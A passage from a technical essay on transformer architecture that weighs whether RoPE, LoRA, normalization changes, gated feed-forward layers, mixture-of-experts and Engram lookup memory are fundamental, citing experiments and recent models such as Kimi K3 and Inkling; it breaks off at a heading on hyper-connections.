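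With these methods, developers who already had a RoPE model needed much less compute to give it a long context. A developer could train on short texts, which require less compute, and extend the model at the end. With GPT-2's learned vectors, the developer would first have had to create vectors for thousands of new positions.

### Models without position encoding

The example of "dog bites man and" ignored the decoder's mask, which provides some information about order. In that text "man" can attend to three tokens, including itself, but in "man bites dog and" it can attend only to itself. The vector for "man" therefore differs between the two texts after one layer, and the second layer can use the difference. Researchers call a model that relies on the mask for order a NoPE model, for "no position encoding".

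Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the mask is enough in principle for a model to work out each token's position. Suppose one head gives equal scores to all tokens it can see, and the value is 1 for the marker that starts the text and 0 for every other token. The head outputs the average of these values, which is 1/t at position t, so it is 0.5 at the second position and 0.25 at the fourth. The feed-forward network can convert this number into the position, and later layers can then compute scores with one part that depends on content and another that depends on distance. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them.

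Kazemnejad and colleagues tested what models learn in practice by training models of 107 million weights from scratch on each of ten tasks, such as copying words, adding numbers and sorting. For most tasks, the training examples had lengths of up to 20 and the test examples up to 40. With every encoding, the models did almost perfectly on the lengths they had trained on. On longer examples, NoPE ranked best overall, just ahead of T5's encoding, ALiBi was in the middle, and sinusoids and RoPE did poorly. The attention patterns of the NoPE models were most similar to those of the models with T5's encoding, which suggests that the NoPE models had learned to use relative distance.

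Small models trained on a single task may not tell us much about language models. Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained the absolute encoding on only the first part of the range, so the later positions first appeared in the test, as *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out. In ordinary language-model training, every position up to the context limit occurs. The 2024 paper found absolute encodings more powerful than NoPE in theory and in experiments.

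At larger scale the results are closer. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) compared a NoPE model of 1.1 billion weights with TinyLlama, which uses RoPE, and found similar performance within the training length of 2,048 tokens. Beyond that length both models degraded, NoPE less than TinyLlama. In the billion-weight models of Kazemnejad and colleagues, NoPE remained stable up to almost twice its training length, and ALiBi was more stable after that. However, Dawes and colleagues summarize earlier work as showing that, within the training length, a pure NoPE model does somewhat worse than one with an explicit encoding.

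NoPE became practical in large models when it was combined with other layers that carry information about order, such as sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the most recent tokens, for example the last 64. If a head averages its window evenly, the outputs at neighbouring positions share 63 of their 64 terms, outputs two positions apart share 62, and outputs 64 or more positions apart share none. The similarity between outputs therefore falls with distance, and a later NoPE layer can use it to estimate how far apart the tokens are. Averaging over the whole text so far is much less informative, because the outputs at positions 990 and 1,000, for example, share 99% of their terms.

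Dawes and colleagues checked this in models of up to 350 million weights that alternate local layers with NoPE layers. The effect was present in the local layers from the start of training, and the NoPE layers learned to use it early. Smaller windows gave a stronger effect and a lower loss. When the windows were large and the local layers also had no RoPE, performance collapsed. A model can therefore omit RoPE from some layers, but only if something else provides information about token order.

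Developers have gradually moved in this direction. Some apply RoPE to only part of each query and key. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential* (2026) reports that Cohere and Meta have released models that omit it in selected layers. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes the recent trend as using RoPE in the local layers and NoPE in the layers that attend to the whole text.

Kimi K3 doesn't use RoPE in any of its 93 layers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion weights and a context of about a million tokens. Raschka knows of no earlier model near the frontier that did without RoPE entirely. Kimi K3's recurrent layers encode the order of tokens instead, and Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* credits this for the model's ability to reach a million tokens without YaRN.

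Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released the same month, has 975 billion weights and replaces RoPE with a learned alternative. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), each attention layer computes a fourth vector for every token and head, alongside the query, key and value. The layer combines this vector with the distance between two tokens to get a number, which it adds to their attention score. This is closer to T5's method than to RoPE, but unlike in T5, the preference for near or distant tokens can vary with the token. The company found that the method extrapolated better to long contexts, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Complete Guide to Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026).

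Smaller experiments suggest a trade-off. In the hybrid models of *Key-Value Means* (2026), applying RoPE to half of each vector generally beat NoPE on long-text tests within the training length, but typically did worse well beyond that length. The difference was larger in *LAWCAT* (2025), which converts ordinary attention into linear attention, a form that needs less computation and has a fixed-size memory. The model stayed accurate from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens without RoPE, but with RoPE its accuracy fell to zero beyond 3,000.

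### RoPE under the five tests

The case for calling RoPE fundamental rests on its wide adoption and its role in extending context lengths. For several years almost every leading open model used it, even though published alternatives were available. Contexts also grew from GPT-2's 1,024 tokens to hundreds of thousands in that period, and many of those models reached the longer lengths by rescaling RoPE's angles.

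This case is strongest on the feasibility test. Interpolation and YaRN gave already trained models context lengths that would otherwise have required much more training on long texts. But RoPE alone was not enough, since RoPE models break down beyond their training length until someone adjusts them. Long contexts also depended on more efficient attention and on software such as FlashAttention. Kimi K3 and Inkling both reach a million tokens without RoPE. It seems fair to say that RoPE helped models reach long contexts sooner and with less compute, but it is harder to argue that long contexts were infeasible without it.

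*Circuit Complexity Bounds for RoPE-based Transformer Architecture* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that RoPE does not lift a known limit on the expressivity of transformers. With a fixed number of layers, a transformer with RoPE still fits into TC0, the class of constant-depth circuits that also contains transformers without it. The new step in the proof shows that such circuits can compute sines and cosines accurately enough. The rest of RoPE is multiplication and addition, which earlier proofs had covered, so each layer adds only a constant amount of depth. Unless TC0 equals NC1, these models cannot evaluate formulas of every length built from AND, OR and NOT.

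This is an upper limit, and position encodings may still differ below it. A one-layer decoder with no position encoding produces the same output at the last word whether the text is "dog bites man and" or "man bites dog and". A decoder with either RoPE or sinusoids can distinguish the two, so this is an argument for encoding position in some way, not for RoPE in particular.

There is little evidence on whether RoPE's advantage over learned position vectors grows with computation. The advantage was larger in the bigger of two EleutherAI models, but that model also trained on different data and for fewer tokens, so the comparison cannot show that scale caused the difference. Experiments that revert RoPE together with other components also cannot show how much of the combined effect comes from RoPE.

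RoPE does worst on the removal test. Kimi K3 dropped it and Inkling replaced it with a different encoding, and both are among the largest open models. They show that a developer can build a very capable model without RoPE, provided that other layers or a different encoding supply token order. They don't show that the change had no drawbacks, because both models differ from their predecessors in many other ways.

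RoPE also fails the replacement test. It changes how a query and a key combine into a score, but leaves the heads, the residual path and the feed-forward networks unchanged. The only part one could call new is the shift from labelling each token with its position to using the distance between tokens, and earlier relative encodings had already made that shift.

Near-universal adoption, the remaining argument, is good evidence that RoPE was better than the alternatives of its time, but poor evidence that language models depend on it. RoPE has no weights to train, takes a few lines of code and adds 1 to 3% to running time, so even a small improvement is reason enough for everyone to adopt it.

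## Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)

A model that uses RoPE applies it every time it processes text, whereas LoRA is needed only while a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model, for example to make it better at writing code. LoRA's updates can then be merged into the weight matrices, which changes their values but adds nothing else to the network. This is the main reason to class LoRA as a fine-tuning method rather than an architectural change.

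### The cost of changing every weight

Full fine-tuning trains all of a model's weights, so the processors have to store each weight, its gradient and the optimizer's records for it. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. At two bytes each for the weight and the gradient and four for each average, the total is 12 bytes per weight. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory for fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights at more than 780 gigabytes, which matches this count. The weights alone account for 130 gigabytes of that.

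Storage is also a problem, because each fine-tuned version is a complete new model. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and takes up 350 gigabytes, so 100 customized versions would take up 35 terabytes.

### Training two thin matrices

Hu, Shen and colleagues guessed in *LoRA* (2021) that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix has a much lower rank than the matrix itself. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent rows it has. In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of a single row, so one column and one row specify the whole matrix. For example, the column (1, 0, 2) times the row (3, 1, 0) gives a matrix with the rows (3, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (6, 2, 0).

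LoRA freezes the pretrained matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, so their product, the change to W, has a rank of at most r. Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8. Then A and B have 32,768 entries each. The optimizer trains 65,536 values instead of 16,777,216, or 1 in 256, and needs gradients and running averages only for the values it trains.

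A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so their product is zero and training begins from exactly the pretrained model. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient of each matrix is proportional to the other. The constant α sets the size of the change. The product is a sum of r rank-1 matrices, and dividing by r turns it into an average, so the first steps are about the same size at any rank. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that the early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers suspected a bug.

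LoRA also reduces arithmetic. For a square matrix of width N, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and N² to compute the gradient of the weights. LoRA avoids the last N² and adds 6Nr for the thin matrices, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr, or about 67% of the original in the example. The time saved is less reliable. Hu and colleagues processed 43.1 tokens per second per processor when training GPT-3 with LoRA, compared with 32.5 for full fine-tuning. But *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports that standard LoRA software tended to be slower than full fine-tuning at the same batch size.

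LoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Applying it with a rank of 4 to only the query and value matrices shrank the file for each customized version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

### Merging the change into the model

The product BA has the same shape as W, so a developer can add the two once and store the sum in place of W. In the rank-1 example, take the input (1, 1, 1). The row (3, 1, 0) turns it into 4, and the column (1, 0, 2) turns that into (4, 0, 8). Multiplying the input by the full 3 by 3 matrix BA also gives (4, 0, 8). Apart from rounding, the network gets the same output whether it computes Wx and BAx separately and adds them or multiplies x by the merged matrix.

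A model with LoRA's updates merged into its weights has the same layers, operations and number of weights as the original, and runs at the same speed on the same software. Only the values of the weights differ, so LoRA doesn't change the architecture. It changes how the model is trained and makes that training more efficient.

Adapter layers, an older method from 2019, would count as an architectural change. They are small extra layers that a developer inserts into a frozen network. Like LoRA, they consist of two thin matrices, but they have an activation function in between, so no one can merge them into W. Hu and colleagues timed a medium-sized GPT-2 on one short text at a time. A pass took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters and 23.9 or 25.8 with them, depending on the adapter design.

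A LoRA adapter (the usual name for a trained pair B and A) is harder to classify if the developer never merges it into W. A company serving many customers can keep one copy of W in memory and compute Wx + (α/r)BAx with each customer's own B and A. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 versions of GPT-3 take 354 gigabytes this way instead of 35 terabytes. Current serving software can process requests for different adapters in the same batch. The extra path stays in the model permanently, but at rank 8 it adds only 0.4% to the multiplications for a matrix of width 4,096.

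This program performs operations that the original did not. But each customer gets the output that a merged model would give, so it seems more accurate to call this a compact way of storing 100 models than a new architecture. It would count as an architectural change if the network selected an adapter for each token, because no single merged matrix could reproduce that. The network would then be a kind of mixture of experts.

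### When LoRA equals full fine-tuning

The original results on GPT-3 were very good.

| Method | Weights trained | WikiSQL | MultiNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| LoRA, smaller adapter | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA, larger adapter | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

WikiSQL tests turning questions into database queries, MultiNLI tests judging whether one sentence follows from another, and SAMSum tests summarizing chats. The first two columns of scores show accuracy, and the last shows word overlap with human summaries. These tasks are fairly easy for a large model, and Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work everywhere. They thought it would probably fail, for example, when adapting a model to a language other than the one it was pretrained on.

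Later comparisons were less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a study of more than 100 tasks in which LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning on a small T5 model. It also cites a 2022 critique, which found that researchers who had earlier claimed parity selected their best checkpoints on the same data they used to report scores.

Biderman and colleagues ran a harder test with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. They trained it on code and on mathematics. For each subject, they used continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and, separately, instruction tuning on about 100 million tokens or fewer of questions and answers. They searched for the best learning rate for each method. The table shows the best scores, measured as the share of problems solved in HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics.

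| Training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.203 | 0.293 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 0.634 | 0.642 |

In continued pretraining on code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match what full fine-tuning achieved with 4 billion. In instruction tuning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning, but for code it did so only at rank 256. At the more common ranks of 16 and 64, it scored 0.358 and 0.417 on code after four passes through the data.

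Biderman and colleagues also found that the change full fine-tuning makes to the weights has a rank 10 to 100 times higher than that of a typical LoRA adapter. This counts against the original guess, at least for continued pretraining, but doesn't refute it, because a low-rank solution might exist even if full fine-tuning does not find one.

LoRA's one advantage in these experiments was that the model kept more of its earlier abilities. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the LoRA model averaged 0.617 on three tests of common sense and school science, against 0.545 for the fully fine-tuned one. For mathematics there was almost no difference.

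Shuttleworth and colleagues (2024) showed in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning change the weights differently even when their scores match. They split each weight matrix into rank-1 components, ordered by size. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing components, whereas LoRA added large new ones, called intruder dimensions, pointing in directions unlike any in the original. In a Llama 2 model tuned on mathematics, shrinking the largest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size reduced forgetting by a third and test accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking original components of similar size made the forgetting worse. When they trained a small encoder on six tasks in turn, merging the adapter after each, the LoRA models forgot the earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model did. So LoRA preserves old abilities better after one round of training, but not necessarily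 after several.

These differences between the resulting models are real, but they are only in the values of the weights, and both models still use the same architecture.

Thinking Machines looked for the conditions under which LoRA matches full fine-tuning, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and ranks from 1 to 512. On instruction and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA followed the same learning curve as full fine-tuning, while lower ranks fell behind once the adapter ran out of capacity. Matching full fine-tuning also required adapters on the feed-forward networks. Adapters on attention alone, where Hu and colleagues had put theirs, did clearly worse even with the same number of trained weights. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, regardless of rank.

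A rough calculation connects this to the Llama 2 results. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and notes that text typically carries about 1 bit per token for a language model. A rank-256 adapter on every matrix of Llama 2 has about 640 million weights, enough for 1.3 billion bits. Twenty billion tokens of code would carry about 15 times as much, but the 73 million tokens of code instructions fit easily. This explains the pattern in the table, but not why a rank-64 adapter, which also had enough room for the instructions, still did worse.

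Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity, because each attempt at a problem yields little more than a mark of right or wrong. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights. Thinking Machines found that rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training just 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised a Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of 13 numbers reached only 83%. But Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and the small updates were not always enough on harder mathematics. For the mathematical version of the model, training about 100,000 values gave an average of 55.0 on six tests, compared with 59.5 for full fine-tuning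 and 37.2 before training.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tuned nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights on 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks. Full fine-tuning had a validation loss at or below LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Raising the rank above 64 brought almost no further improvement. When a model is being taught new facts, a higher rank may not be enough to close any remaining gap. In *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026), the loss levelled off as the rank rose but kept falling with larger base models.

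LoRA performs very close to full fine-tuning for most instruction tuning and reinforcement learning if the adapters cover all layers and the learning rate is right. It is a poor substitute when the model has to learn from billions of tokens.

### QLoRA and other variants

LoRA still requires keeping the frozen weights in memory. Dettmers and colleagues reduced each weight to 4 bits, which allows 16 possible values. Because trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, the team spaced the values so that each represents about the same number of weights. The processor converts each matrix back to 16 bits when needed and passes gradients through it to the adapters, which stay in 16 bits. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-weight LLaMA model from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, so it fit on a single processor. In their tests, the results matched those of 16-bit fine-tuning.

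Most other variants aim at better accuracy, and their benefits are doubtful. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that 46 of 64 earlier papers had reported results at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate separately for plain LoRA and nine variants, all ten performed within 1 to 2% of each other. The best learning rate for LoRA is usually at least ten times that for full fine-tuning. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) attributes this to the commonly used values of α being too small.

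### LoRA under the five tests

The case for LoRA's importance is that it lets more people adapt large models. Before QLoRA, fine-tuning a model of 65 billion weights took a cluster of processors. Afterwards, a small laboratory could do it in a day on one processor. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a project that used LoRA and reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of a model of 1.5 billion weights for about $9. LoRA clearly passes the feasibility test, but as with FlashAttention, that doesn't make it an architectural change.

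LoRA fails the expressivity test. Merging a LoRA update only changes the values of the model's existing weights, so full fine-tuning could have produced the same model. Limiting the rank shrinks the set of models LoRA can produce, but *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) cites an earlier proof that rank-r LoRA can still express any adaptation of rank r.

On the scaling test, LoRA never saves more than a third of the arithmetic, however large the model. The reduction in trained weights does grow, from 256-fold at a width of 4,096 to 768-fold at GPT-3's width of 12,288, with the rank fixed at 8. O'Neill and colleagues found that the gap in loss between LoRA and full fine-tuning narrowed from 0.008 to 0.003 as models grew from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, but Biderman and colleagues found that it widened with more data in continued pretraining. Neither trend resembles the transformer's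 growing advantage over the LSTM.

Under the removal test, a developer with enough hardware can use full fine-tuning instead of LoRA and get a model that is as good or slightly better, although a company that serves hundreds of customized models would find LoRA much harder to give up. Under the replacement test, LoRA did replace the idea that every adapted model must be a complete new copy. But that idea was about how to adapt and store models, and LoRA left the design of the network unchanged.

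### Low-rank matrices built into a network

Thin matrices like LoRA's do change the architecture when they replace W instead of correcting it. A layer built as BA from the start, with a width of 4,096 and a rank of 512, has a quarter of the weights of a full matrix, and it compresses each input vector to 512 numbers before expanding it again. DeepSeek's models use multi-head latent attention, which relies on such a bottleneck to shrink the KV cache.

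One could also multiply out this BA into an ordinary matrix, so the possibility of merging doesn't settle the matter alone. But merging a LoRA model loses only the convenience of swapping adapters, whereas multiplying out a built-in bottleneck loses the short vector that reduced the layer's computation. A designer also can't load an existing full-rank W into the narrow layer without losing information. The sum W + BA doesn't have this restriction, because W still carries all 4,096 dimensions of the input.

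## Changes to normalization, feed-forward layers and residual connections

Some recent models also use low-rank bottlenecks in their feed-forward layers, the part of the block that has grown most since GPT-2. A feed-forward layer has about 20 million weights in the largest GPT-2 and about 30 billion in Kimi K3, though Kimi K3 uses only a small fraction of them for any one token. Developers have also changed the normalization and, in some 2026 models, the residual path, which had been a plain sum since 2017.

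### Normalization

*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong et al., 2020) explains why GPT-2's pre-norm order is easier to train than the post-norm order of the 2017 transformer. In a post-norm network of any depth, the gradients for the last layers are large at the start of training. Developers therefore needed a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises over several thousand steps. On a small German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model scored 8.45 BLEU without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models did comparably well without warm-up.

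Pre-norm helps because the sum on the residual path grows with depth. If 100 sublayers add independent outputs of similar size, the sum is about ten times as large as any one of them. The final normalization divides by that amount, which also shrinks the gradients. However, a late layer has little influence on the sum unless it learns to produce larger outputs. The new residual designs described below partly address this problem.

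Zhang and Sennrich (2019) simplified the operation itself in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. For a vector x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and with a learned scale g and shift b, the old and new formulas are

LayerNorm(x) = g · (x − μ) / σ + b

RMSNorm(x) = g · x / √(mean of x²)

Unlike layer normalization, RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean or add a shift. Quality stayed about the same, and running time fell by 7 to 64% depending on the model, with the transformer at the low end. RMSNorm has since become standard. DeepSeek also uses it in the vision encoder trained from scratch for its latest model, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

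A later change applies normalization inside attention, to the queries and keys:

score = RMSNorm(q) · RMSNorm(k) / √d

Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) normalized queries and keys in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* to keep training stable. In a model with 8 billion parameters, attention scores had grown so large that the softmax put nearly all the weight on one token, and training diverged. After normalization, and before any learned scale is applied, a query and a key of 64 numbers each have length 8, so their attention score, which is the dot product divided by 8, can't exceed 8. Normalizing them mainly reduces the risk of a failed run and does much less for a run that would have been stable anyway.

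Normalization therefore does best on the feasibility test, because it lets developers train networks that would otherwise diverge. But no particular form seems essential. *DeepNet* (Wang et al., 2022) trained a post-norm transformer with 1,000 layers by rescaling the residual path and the initial weights. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu et al., 2025) replaced the normalization in LLaMA models of up to 70 billion weights with a scaled tanh function, and the training loss was about the same. Like most refinements, these changes don't alter the TC0 limit or the organizing idea of the block. There is little evidence that switching from LayerNorm to RMSNorm helps more at larger scale.

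### Gated feed-forward networks

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, added a second expanding matrix to the feed-forward network and multiplied the two expansions together, entry by entry. Leaving out the shifts, the old and new formulas are

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁)W₂

SwiGLU(x) = (swish(xW₁) ⊗ xV)W₂

Here swish(z) is z times a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z, and ⊗ is the entry-by-entry product. One expansion acts as a gate on the other, so an entry of the product can be large only if the corresponding entries of both expansions are large.

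The extra matrix would have given the layer 50% more weights, so Shazeer cut the inner width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the total the same. In an encoder-decoder model pretrained on web text, the loss was 1.677 with ReLU's hard cut-off, 1.679 with GELU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. GELU's smooth curve made no real difference, while the gate lowered the loss by 2.4%. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success of such designs, "as all else, to divine benevolence".

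SwiGLU became standard anyway. Kimi K3 keeps the gate but replaces the activation function with one named SiTU. Kimi (2026), the team that developed the model, reports that SiTU better controls the size of activations.

### Which published improvements carry over

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of improvements to the transformer, including SwiGLU, but hardly anyone adopted most of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google (2021) tested about 50 variants to see whether the published gains would hold in a different codebase and on different tasks.

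Their baseline was a T5-style encoder-decoder model with 223 million weights, pre-norm order and relative position encoding. They matched each variant to the baseline's approximate number of weights or amount of computation where possible, and used the baseline's hyperparameters throughout. They pretrained each variant on web text, then fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained each variant separately on English-to-German translation.

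Most variants brought no meaningful improvement. SwiGLU lowered the pretraining loss from the baseline of 1.838 to 1.789, and other gated activations did about as well. RMSNorm lowered the baseline loss to 1.821 and ran slightly faster. Separate input and output embedding tables, mixture-of-experts layers and another method of adding many rarely used weights also helped. Dynamic convolutions, which replace attention with short filters, did not help, and neither did the Funnel Transformer, which shortens the sequence between layers. ReZero, which replaces normalization with a learned multiplier on each sublayer's output, made the results clearly worse.

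Narang and colleagues noticed that most of the successful changes were either minor or had been developed in the same codebase they used. They suspected that many published gains depend on implementation details. They recommended that researchers test a change in more than one codebase and on a wide range of tasks, keep the hyperparameters fixed, and report how much results vary between repeated runs.

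One objection to the study is that fixed hyperparameters favour the baseline, since a design that needs a different learning rate will look worse than it is. The models were also small. The study would have missed a change that helps only in large models or on long texts, so it provides little evidence about most of the attention designs of the 2020s. But its results for the rest of the block have held up well. Gated activations, RMSNorm and mixture of experts all improved results in the 2021 study, and all three are now common in leading open models.

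### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

An ordinary feed-forward network uses all its weights on every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer holds many feed-forward networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues introduced the modern version in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), a few months before the transformer. They placed it between LSTM layers and built models of up to 137 billion weights.

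The layer first applies a router, a learned matrix with one column per expert, which turns the token's vector x into one score for each expert. It keeps the k highest scores and converts them into weights g that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of what those k experts produce:

y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts

For example, suppose four experts get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. Only the first two experts run. The softmax of 2 and 1 gives 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73 · E₁(x) + 0.27 · E₂(x).

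Without a correction, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to get more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it still more, and the rest stay untrained. Uneven loads also leave processors idle, because different experts usually run on different processors. Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the scores and a penalty for unequal use. But a strong penalty interferes with learning to predict the next token, so DeepSeek V3 relied mainly on adjustable biases. The software adds each expert's bias to its score when choosing the top k, but not when computing the weights g. After every training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

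*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps these biases and adds a slight penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text. In its first several layers, a fixed hash function replaces the learned choice of experts. It assigns experts by the token's identity, so a given token always goes to the same ones, whatever its context. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which also processes images, keeps separate biases for image and text tokens, because the total load can be balanced even when the load from each type is not. Kimi K3 sets the allocation directly from the quantiles of the router's scores, so developers no longer have to tune a sensitive setting.

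*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) changed the experts in two ways. It split each expert into several smaller ones and ran proportionally more of them. Running 8 of 64 quarter-size experts instead of 2 of 16 full-size ones raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to 4.4 billion with the same amount of computation. It also added shared experts, which run for every token and hold common knowledge that the others would each have to learn otherwise. The resulting 16-billion-weight model performed about as well as the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 with roughly 40% of the computation.

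Kimi K3 continues in this direction, with 896 experts per layer, of which 16 run for each token, and two shared experts. Storing this many experts takes a lot of memory, so K3 adds a type of bottleneck that Raschka compares to multi-head latent attention. The layer compresses the token's vector before the chosen experts process it and expands the result afterwards. According to Kimi's model card, the vector's width is 7,168 outside the bottleneck and 3,584 inside it, and each expert has an inner width of 3,072. A gated expert has three matrices, so it holds 3 × 3,584 × 3,072, or about 33 million, weights. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts hold 2.7 trillion weights, nearly the whole model. Without the bottleneck, they would hold twice as many.

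### Total and active weights

A single figure for the size of an MoE model is misleading. The total number of weights determines how much memory the model needs, since the router may send a token to any expert. The number of active weights, those used for a given token, determines how much computation that token requires.

| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
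| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without lookup memory | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |

The figure for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash applies when it generates text. When processing a prompt, the model uses only 8 billion weights per token, because most prompt tokens skip the upper half of the network. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, and Kimi recommends running it on at least 64 linked processors. By the rule of 2 FLOP per active weight, though, it needs only about a twenty-seventh as much computation per token as a dense network of the same size, which uses all its weights for every token.

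*K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a dense model with 32 billion weights and an MoE model with 36 billion, of which 4 billion are active. The MoE model came within a few points of the dense one on every benchmark. These are two finished models rather than an ablation, but the result suggests that total size matters a great deal to quality and that most of a dense network's computation on any one token is unnecessary. Total size is far from the only factor, though. Before post-training, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash roughly matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the total weights and a quarter of the active ones. Its developers attribute this partly to better data.

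One argument for considering MoE fundamental is that it abandons the earlier principle that every weight takes part in every computation. It also passes the feasibility test more clearly than anything else in the block, because it saves computation. On the removal test, a developer can still build a good dense model without MoE, as the 32-billion-weight model shows, but at the largest sizes a dense model would need a prohibitive amount of computation.

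The opposing view is that MoE is a way to add capacity with little extra computation. An MoE layer can be seen as a very wide feed-forward network in which the router sets most of the inner entries to zero, so a large enough dense network could do much the same with more computation. MoE also leaves the rest of the transformer unchanged, and it worked between LSTM layers before the transformer existed. Evidence on the scaling test conflicts. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark et al., 2022) found that the advantage over dense models shrank as models grew, while *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski et al., 2024) found that it widened when expert size and training length were well chosen.

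Mixture-of-experts seems more accurately described as a way to add capacity with little extra compute. But it saves so much compute that the biggest open models depend on it, and they don't depend on RoPE or SwiGLU in the same way.

### Engram, a lookup memory

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has another 196 billion weights that involve even less computation. They belong to Engram, a memory that stores vectors for short sequences of tokens. Much of what a language model learns is fixed phrases and names, which a transformer otherwise has to reassemble from their parts over several layers but can look up in a table in one step.

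At each position, Engram takes the last two, three and four tokens, after merging equivalent forms of the same token. Eight hash functions map each of these three sequences to one row in each of eight tables. There are far more possible sequences than rows, so some must share a row, but two that collide in one table will rarely collide in the others. The tables have different prime lengths to keep collisions independent. Engram joins the retrieved rows, and a gate that depends on the network's current vector for the token sets how much of the result to add. After "New York", for example, the gate can let through more or less of the stored vector depending on what the text is about.

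Each table has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers. Two layers have 24 tables each, which gives the 196 billion weights, but the model reads only 12,288 of them for each token. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the software can fetch the rows from the computer's ordinary memory before the network uses them. This is harder with MoE, because the router's choice depends on the previous layer's output.

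Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* by moving some of the weights of a 27-billion-weight MoE model from experts to lookup tables. With total weights and computation held equal, the score rose by 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 5.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The gain in reasoning is harder to explain if the tables only store facts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the tables free the early layers from reconstructing phrases, leaving more of the network's depth for reasoning. Like MoE, Engram is mainly a way to add capacity without adding much computation. One large model is not yet enough evidence to judge how much developers would lose by dropping Engram.

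### Hyper-connections and mHC

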